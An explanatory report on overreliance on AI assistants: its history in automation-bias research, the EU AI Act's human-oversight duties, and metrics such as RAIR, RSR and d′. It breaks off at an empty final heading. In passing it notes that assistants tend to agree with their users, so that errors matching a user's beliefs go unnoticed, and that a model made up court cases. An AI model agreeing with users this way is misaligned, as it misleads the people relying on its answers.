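# Measuring Whether an AI Assistant's Design Reduces User Overreliance

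## What is overreliance, and how does it differ from trust or frequent use?

Overreliance on AI means accepting or acting on an AI system's output when that output is wrong. The idea comes from research on autopilots, industrial control rooms and medical software, where people supervised machines that were usually right. It applies equally to the AI assistants that people now consult about health, code, law and money. The European Union's AI Act addresses the underlying tendency under an older name, automation bias. People often confuse overreliance with trust or frequent use, so these terms need clear definitions before anyone can judge whether a change to an assistant's design reduces overreliance.

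Overreliance means accepting an AI assistant's output when it is wrong. Suppose a café owner has a supply contract that renews for another year unless she gives notice by 1 November. She uploads it to an AI assistant and asks for the deadline. If the assistant answers 1 December and she puts that date in her calendar, she is overrelying on it. If it gives the correct date but she dismisses it because she remembers something about December, she is underrelying on it, which means rejecting an output that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart. An owner who disbelieves everything the assistant produces doesn't meet this standard, because she avoids the wrong date but also rejects correct answers.

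The definition of overreliance doesn't depend on a user's motives or on how careful they felt they were being. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as something a person does, usually without intending to hand over responsibility. One of its examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

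### Trust, use and emotional dependence

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

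People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The café owner may think poorly of AI assistants and use the date anyway, because it is late and her lawyer charges by the hour. So if users report less trust in a survey after a redesign, we still don't know whether any of them caught an additional mistake.

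Overreliance also differs from frequent use. An accountant who consults an assistant fifty times a day and checks every figure is a heavy user but does not overrely, while the café owner overrelied on the answer to a single question. Parasuraman and Riley's influential 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation*, used these terms a little differently, with "use" meaning the choice to switch automation on or off and "misuse" meaning overreliance. Heavy use raises a separate concern that Ibrahim and colleagues call overdependence, a habit, built up over months, of letting the system do one's thinking, with a gradual loss of skill. This can happen even if every answer is correct.

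Emotional dependence concerns attachment. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as involving intense emotional need and craving, and cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened attachment. Someone in that group may still be good at spotting factual errors, such as a wrong date. Attachment might make people more willing to accept a chatbot's factual answers, but Ibrahim and colleagues leave that question to future research.

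### From control rooms and cockpits to clinics

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described much of the problem while writing about chemical plants and similar industries. Engineers automated a process because the machine could run it better than a person, and then left a person to watch the machine. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

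Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure in paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

Aviation researchers then divided the errors into two types: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The wrong date in the café owner's calendar is an error of commission. If she had asked for a list of every deadline in the contract and had not noticed that the assistant left out the notice date, that would have been an error of omission. Behind both is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

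In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both types in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students flew eight short flights, tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and pressing buttons as they passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

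Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events. Students without it, facing the same six events, missed 0.18. The aided group also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments in front of them showed the correct state, and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. Yet these students did not think highly of the aid. It correctly notified them of 94% of events, and on average they guessed 81%. They underrated the system and obeyed it anyway, which is about as clear a separation of trust from reliance as an experiment could give. (Students in a part-time simulation had little at stake, so the size of the effect in a real cockpit could well differ.)

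Researchers had long studied automation bias separately from complacency, the poor monitoring that Bainbridge described. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two in one account based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

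By 2012, researchers had also studied overreliance in medicine, where software was suggesting diagnoses and prescriptions. In a doctoral thesis that year, Goddard reviewed the studies and pooled the trials that compared wrong computer advice with no advice. Wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, with about 54% of decisions wrong with bad advice and about 42% without it. In four studies that recorded people's answers before and after the advice, people changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11% of cases. Goddard also found that few studies had set out to measure the effect, and that the healthcare studies rarely stated how often the software was right, which makes their rates hard to compare.

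In a later, more deliberate experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with current AI tools. They cite evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and from everyday writing, where a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed and the opinions they held. They report that evidence for the bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They are cautious about the size of the bias, which seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must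 answer for the result.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking takes immediate effort from the user. To verify the deadline, the café owner has to find the renewal clause, work out which definitions apply and count the days, which is most of the work she was hoping to avoid. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Generative systems add to the burden because they produce so much. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu observe in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, that reviewing a three-page draft takes longer than glancing at an autocompleted word.

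When a system is usually reliable, most checks find no errors. People learn that checking is wasted effort, and they have lost the habit by the time an error comes. Bainbridge noted that operators do not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long period, so the system that looks safest may get the least scrutiny.

A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed in the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), first built up that kind of credibility. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions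 first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of that early credibility from the effect of the wrong suggestions themselves. The researchers also chose the error rate of 12 in 40.

Errors are also harder to spot in text because they look like the correct text around them. The pilot of a simulated aircraft could check the aid's instruction against a gauge, but an assistant can write "1 December" or "1 November" in the same confident sentence, with nothing on the screen to mark either as a guess. Passi and colleagues describe users treating an answer's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues add that assistants tend to agree with their users, so an error that matches what the user already believed is especially likely to go unnoticed. This explanation is popular and probably right, but it has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *Augmentation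 or erosion* considers it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but notes that none of the clinical studies it found had tested this directly.

Finally, people misjudge whether they or the system is more likely to be right. They overrate the system or underrate themselves, and either mistake makes them more likely to accept its advice. The annotation experiment fits this pattern, since people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its errors. Goddard's own results with 26 British general practitioners fit it too. The doctors' willingness to change a prescription varied with their trust in the particular system, their confidence in their own decision and the difficulty of the case, but not significantly with their trust in such software in general. However, Skitka's students followed their aid even though they underrated its accuracy, so correcting people's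 estimates of a system's accuracy will not always change what they do.

### When heavy reliance is reasonable

Some of this deference makes sense. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person answers 60% of questions correctly at some task and an AI system answers 99.999% correctly. A person who is unsure is better off accepting the system's answer, because over 100,000 questions the system would make about one mistake and the person working alone would make about 40,000. Under the definition used here, which is based on the outcome, the person has still overrelied if they accept the system's one wrong answer. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that accepting an answer is appropriate whenever the person should expect the system to do better than they would.

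Passi and colleagues prefer the second approach for generative AI, but it is hard to apply because it requires knowing how accurate the system is on the kind of question at hand. A general-purpose assistant can be excellent at one thing and poor at the next while sounding the same. The stakes matter too. If an assistant misreads one contract date in fifty, and a missed deadline would cost the café owner €5,000, relying on an unchecked answer has an expected loss of €100, so checking the contract is worth five minutes. At the same error rate, the running time of a film would not be worth checking. Grading outcomes is cruder, but an experimenter who knows which answers are wrong can do it without estimating accuracy or stakes. It works as long as nobody assumes that every instance of overreliance was an unreasonable decision.

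Aiming for less reliance does not work. Skitka's aid caused several errors per student, and taking it away would have prevented them but lowered the students' overall performance. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

In Goddard's study, general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 520 simulated cases, saw computer advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their prescriptions. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. In 5.2% of cases, they changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one after seeing the advice, which is the error that worries regulators. But a doctor who copied every recommendation would have scored 70%, so the group must have failed to follow correct advice in at least 11.7% of cases. A design that only made these doctors more suspicious of the advice would probably have lowered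 their scores. Copying everything, however, would have meant accepting all 156 wrong recommendations. To score above 70%, a doctor had to identify some of those without rejecting as many of the 364 correct ones.

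## Which laws ask designers to prevent overreliance, and what do they demand?

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation covering AI systems in every sector, is the most prominent law to address overreliance, but its requirements are modest. For a limited class of systems, the supplier must enable the people supervising the system to stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify what share of the system's errors they must catch.

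### The duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the bodies that develop or market an AI system, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and have the ability and authority to correct, override or stop it. The article covers only systems that the Act treats as high-risk.

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do. On the European Commission's *Article 14* page, point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring it for anomalies. Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The remaining points cover interpreting the output correctly, disregarding or overriding it, and stopping the system. All the points apply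 only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Being "aware" of overreliance is a weak requirement. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 50 applicants at each of two firms, and a reviewer at each firm checks the rejections. One reviewer catches 45 of the mistakes and the other catches five. If both remember the provider's notice about automation bias, both are aware of their tendency to overrely, and the literal wording of point (b) doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't limit how many correct rejections a reviewer can overturn, so someone who overturned every rejection would pass too.

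People who know that an aid makes errors can still miss many of them. The students in Skitka's study knew their cockpit aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Article 14 sets one concrete check, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for instance by matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves what enabling awareness of overreliance involves.

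The AI Act's drafting history offers little guidance on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, traced the term back to the Commission's draft of April 2021 and found almost no explanation for it. A passage from the European Parliament referred to experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement, and called for training and safer design to overcome the bias, but the final law omits it. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law had named any cognitive bias.

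### Why many AI assistants fall outside it

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, as some medical software is, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may be among the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system's tendency to induce automation bias does not affect its classification, so an assistant does not become high-risk just because users accept its fluent answers without checking them.

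The café owner's assistant is a general-purpose tool, and finding a deadline in a supply contract is not a listed use. Its provider therefore owes her no duty under Article 14, although the wrong date could tie her to a supplier for another year. The Act does require that users of such assistants be told they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not help her judge whether the deadline is right. That requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

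A company that puts a general-purpose assistant to a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the Article 14 duty itself. The assistant's original maker must normally help by handing over documentation and describing known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, which would leave the new provider responsible for making its reviewers aware of errors that it knows little about.

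Some systems with a listed use are also exempt. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide through its own assessment that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still defer to software that only "supports" a decision, and that Article 14(4)(b) cannot protect them once the provider has classified the system as lower-risk. They suggest requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before using the exception.

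The EU narrowed the product route with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or convenience, from the definition of a safety component. A system whose failure would endanger health or safety still counts as one. So a voice assistant that explains a machine's menus would probably fall outside the definition, unless a wrong explanation could hurt someone.

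### What the organisations using AI must do

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also monitor the system in operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The article does not mention automation bias. Deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so a hospital can decide how many scans each radiologist reviews in an hour.

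Article 4 sets a more general duty on AI literacy for providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. Until 2026 they had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Now they need only take measures to support its development, and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Legislators cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The law firm Lewis Silkin advises clients that this means documenting training programmes without having to certify anyone's competence. It adds that Article 26(2) still imposes the stricter competence and training requirements on deployers of high-risk systems.

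### Does the duty fall on the wrong party?

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the way the Act assigns responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, as EU product safety law traditionally makes the maker responsible for the product. But the bias arises in the deployer's reviewers. Psychologists have linked it to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and whether people must answer for the outcome. A provider controls few of these, though it does control the interface, the instructions and how the system presents information.

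A provider might design a benefits agency's review screen to show the evidence beside each recommendation. If the agency then gives every caseworker 300 files a day, the screen may make little difference, even though the provider has done what it could. Article 26 does not explicitly require the agency to consider how the workload affects its caseworkers' attention.

The wording also gives providers two poor incentives. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply notify overseers that automation bias exists and treat the duty as met. A provider anxious about compliance might instead push overseers to reject outputs, for instance by attaching doubts to them. The provider would look diligent, but the deployer and the people affected by the decisions would be harmed when overseers rejected correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have preferred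 this kind of error because it at least keeps decisions in human hands. Rejecting correct outputs is still underreliance, and anyone who measured only how many wrong outputs people rejected would mistake it for success.

Their other main objection is that awareness of automation bias is hard to prove. Courts regularly establish other states of mind, such as criminal intent, but automation bias shows up as a pattern across many decisions. A doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation may have weighed it carefully and been unlucky. Goddard could see the pattern among general practitioners only because the study covered hundreds of cases with known right answers.

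A legal dispute will often involve a single decision, and re-enacting its conditions as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a psychological test of the overseer would be strong evidence, since researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers knew about automation bias and check time-stamped records for signs of inattention. Approving 200 files at four seconds each would suggest inattention. Slower approvals would be much less informative, because people can look at a file for a long time and still defer to the machine.

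Proof is even harder when nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which an AI system shortlists job candidates and its provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the human overseer looks at the list and approves it.

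Whether the overseer overrelied depends on whether the shortlist was unfair. The provider's threshold is not enough to decide this, because EU discrimination law has depended more on context and judicial judgement than on statistics. With groups this small, inviting one more woman would have raised the ratio from 75% to 100%. Errors are even harder to establish in court proceedings, another high-risk area, because only another legal procedure can establish that a judgment was wrong.

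This objection is sound for matters of judgement but weaker when evidence can settle the question. A biopsy can show whether a tumour was present, and a certificate can show whether an applicant holds the qualification that the software reported missing. A regulator could also test overseers on cases with known answers before any dispute arises, instead of trying to reconstruct one person's state of mind afterwards.

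Laux and Ruschemeier themselves best answer the objection that the duty is empty. They read effectiveness as the legal standard for all of Article 14, including point (b), because the article requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*. On this reading, a provider cannot comply by issuing a notice without finding out whether it changed anything, and repeated automation bias among overseers could be evidence of a breach.

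They apply the same reply to deployers. If lawmakers thought automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, then the "competence, training and support" that Article 26(2) requires should include dealing with it, at least as far as the deployer controls its causes. The benefits agency would then be responsible for the 300 files a day.

The reply is a persuasive reading of the text, because the alternative makes the word "effectively" almost meaningless. But it does not specify how effective the measures must be. A provider whose redesign raised error detection from 20% to 30% could call its measures effective, and a regulator could answer that overseers still miss most errors. Laux and Ruschemeier would leave the detail to technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI. They would prefer those standards to cover other biases too, including distrust of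 an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person.

### The timetable and the draft standard

Nobody can enforce these requirements yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up supervisory authorities. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

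The amendment may still limit how Article 14 applies in some industries. It allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. AI in machinery moves out of the Act's direct scope, and similar requirements are to follow under machinery law.

Older systems also get a grace period. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, after which all the obligations apply. This could discourage providers from substantially rebuilding an old interface to help users catch errors, since the rebuild might bring duties they could otherwise avoid.

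Much now depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU lists in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

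The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it shares Article 14's focus on providers. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, includes clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", which has two parts, one on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it.

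The heading on testing is encouraging, because Article 14(4)(b) does not mention testing. But clause 5.5 and the clause after it both start on page 21, so awareness and testing together take up less than a page. That is enough space to require a test but probably too little to define one, with sample sizes, error rates and a pass mark. By comparison, the requirements for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. The draft also has clauses on overload, on overriding or reversing an output, and on what to do when people cannot intervene in real time.

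DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its public enquiry closed on 7 October. Two weeks later, the European Parliament's researchers still counted every AI Act standard except the one on quality management as unfinished, so the enquiry had not yet produced a final text. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure that the bodies writing these standards work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

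AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, issued its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to give providers practical recommendations until the standards are available.

### Laws on automated decisions and on dependence

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorise. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at how much a bank's lending decision depended on the score in practice. If the score was decisive, the decision could count as automated even though a bank employee could depart from the score.

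Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with fully aware overseers, and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court's test depends on what people do with the output, so it is closer to a measure of reliance than a test of awareness would be. But it does not distinguish good reliance from bad, so a loan officer who always follows an accurate score would get the same result as one who always follows a poor score.

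The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. California's more detailed privacy regulations count human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions rule out rubber-stamping, but a reviewer could meet them all and still miss most errors. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have rules on human involvement that are less specific than the AI Act's, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

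China's rules refer to reliance more directly. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to keep minors from relying excessively on their services or becoming addicted to them. Separate rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, have been in force since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of these rules in December 2025 that would have required providers to assess how dependent users were becoming and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

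These rules target dependence more than undetected errors. A teenager who copies a chatbot's false answer into an essay after two minutes of use has overrelied on it, but would never see a two-hour reminder. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours every night would see the reminder each time, even if they noticed every factual mistake it made.

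## How is overreliance measured?

To measure overreliance, researchers give people questions with known answers, show them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and record whether they follow it. Usually a participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this sequence, or a longer version of it, in 20. The sequence comes from older research on how people take advice from one another.

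The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Suppose a paralegal answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether supply contracts renew automatically. She gets 60 right on her own, and the assistant gets 80 right. The table shows one way her final answers might turn out, with the labels that Raees and Papangelis list for three approaches to measurement.

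| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
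| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

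With the advice, she is right 70 times, up from 60. How much she overrelied depends on which rows one counts and what one divides by.

### Measures based on the final answer

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. The paralegal's is 74%, because she accepted 62 right outputs and 12 wrong ones. The rate doesn't show whether agreeing was a good idea, since anyone who always copies the assistant scores 100%, however accurate it is. It also includes the 50 questions that she and the assistant both got right from the start.

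Final accuracy is the share of final answers that are right, here 70%. It is close to what an employer or a patient cares about, but it combines two opposite mistakes. Her 30 errors are 12 wrong outputs that she accepted and 18 right ones that she rejected. If a redesign led her to accept 18 wrong outputs and reject 12 right ones, her accuracy would still be 70%.

The traditional view therefore keeps the two mistakes apart:

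Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs = 18 ÷ 80 = 22.5%

The error detection rate is 100% minus the overreliance rate, so a person who accepts 60% of the wrong outputs catches 40%. The underreliance rate is the same as the false alarm rate. Researchers need both the overreliance and underreliance rates, since a person who rejects everything never overrelies but also rejects every correct output.

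Neither rate measures whether the advice changed anyone's mind. The paralegal accepted 12 wrong outputs, but nine of them matched a wrong answer she had already given without help.

### Measures based on changes of mind

The switch rate uses the first answer. It is the number of times a person abandons their own answer for the AI's, divided by the number of times the two disagreed at first. The paralegal disagreed with the assistant 40 times and switched 15 times, so her switch rate is 37.5%. Twelve of those switches corrected a mistake and three introduced one, but the rate counts them all alike. (For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the original gap. Someone who first guesses €100, sees €200 and settles on €150 has a weight of 0.5.)

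Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the switches by whether they helped. Their two measures are now common:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

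The paralegal's RAIR is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%, and her RSR is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. A perfect score is 100% on both, which Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach.

They leave out the four combinations in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong because, they argue, nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI from the start relied on the advice or on themselves. They also see an ethical difference between an AI system that leads a competent person into a mistake and one that confirms a mistake the person would have made anyway.

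That reasoning suits an experiment about influence better than it suits human oversight. An overseer's job is to stop wrong outputs, and a wrong output that matches the overseer's own mistake does the same damage as any other. RSR therefore misses the errors that an assistant makes by agreeing with its user. When a question has more than two possible answers, a user can also switch from one wrong answer to another, and neither measure counts this. For example, the café owner might first think the deadline is 1 October, then accept the assistant's answer of 1 December, when both dates are wrong.

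The overreliance rate depends as much on the denominator as on which rows are counted. The paralegal's rate is 60% in the traditional view but 30% in the appropriateness view, because she followed wrong advice in three of the ten cases where she had started out right. The overreliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those three cases by all 40 initial disagreements, which gives 7.5%, although their table of combinations uses the broader definition. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from two experiments has to check the formulas first.

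RAIR and RSR are easy to misread when people rarely change their minds. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw the advice without explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. This means they switched to right advice in 29.6% of the cases where they had been wrong, and to wrong advice in 28.1% of the cases where they had been right. Because these rates are almost the same, the high RSR is weak evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice, though the researchers took it as a sign that they could.

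If a person switches at random 30% of the time, their RAIR will be 30% and their RSR 70%, and the two will add up to 100% whatever the switching rate. The sum was 101.5% for the group without explanations and 108.3% for a group that also saw which words had influenced the AI, which is better but still not much discernment. Neither measure alone would show this. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to follow the AI.

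Both measures also require a first answer from the participant, and asking for one may change the behaviour under study. A person who has committed to an answer has already thought about the question, which many users of AI assistants have not. Each measure also counts only the cases where the participant's first answer was right, or only those where it was wrong, so two participants' RSR figures can be based on different questions.

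The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, labels all eight combinations according to whether the outcome was good or bad. It assesses whether an AI system's influence on a person does more good than harm, using odds ratios instead of proportions. Two of the 22 reviewed experiments use this approach. A simple odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer before and after the advice. The paralegal's odds rose from 60 to 40 before the advice to 70 to 30 after it, which gives a ratio of about 1.56. A ratio above one means that the advice did more good than harm overall, but it can hide substantial harm. If an AI system rescued 30 patients from a doctor's mistakes and led the same doctor into 20 new ones, the ratio would still be above one. The terminology is also unintuitive, since correcting a mistake by following right advice counts as "beneficial overreliance".

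### Telling suspicion from discernment

A person can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or just by rejecting more answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose separating the two with signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing how well people or machines distinguish signal from noise. In their account, sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one given the same evidence.

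One can picture each AI answer as producing some suspicion in the reader. Wrong answers produce more on average, but some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reader rejects an answer when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and the average for right ones, and response bias is where the reader puts the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the reader reject more answers, both wrong and right, but does not change sensitivity.

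The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A person who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all rejects both at the same rate, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose a company tests two designs of an assistant on 200 answers, 20 of which are wrong. It assumes that people correct every error they catch and replace every right answer they reject with a wrong one.

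| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Right answers rejected (of 180) | 9 | 36 |
| Overreliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| d′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| Final accuracy | 88.5% | 78% |

Design B made people more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since d′ is almost the same for both designs. Measuring only overreliance, which falls from 70% to 40%, would make design B look like a great success. If people using design A had lowered their threshold for rejecting answers until they rejected 36 right ones, they would be expected to catch about 12 errors too. Accuracy falls with design B because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a smaller rise in the false alarm rate outweighs a larger rise in the detection rate. A design with which people caught 12 errors and rejected only nine right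 answers would have a d′ of about 1.90 and an accuracy of 91.5%.

Design B could still be the better choice in some places. It catches six more errors and rejects 27 more right answers, so it is better if a missed error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, which may well be true in cancer screening. Often a rejected answer only has to be checked again, and then the accuracy figures in the table understate how well both designs perform. A hospital might reasonably want more suspicious readers, but it should know that this is what Design B provides, and that telling readers to be more careful might have had the same effect at much lower cost.

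The same problem arises with scores that combine several kinds of outcome. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no difference between the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow right advice and their effect on willingness to follow wrong advice, and it warns against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. When most of the advice is right, people can raise a score like this by following it more often.

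Signal detection requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and for unfair outputs that means choosing a standard of fairness first, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge. The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. When people catch every error or none, z is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the figures. d′ is also unstable when there are few errors to catch. If people using design A had caught eight errors instead of six, d′ would have been 1.39.

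### What the mistakes cost

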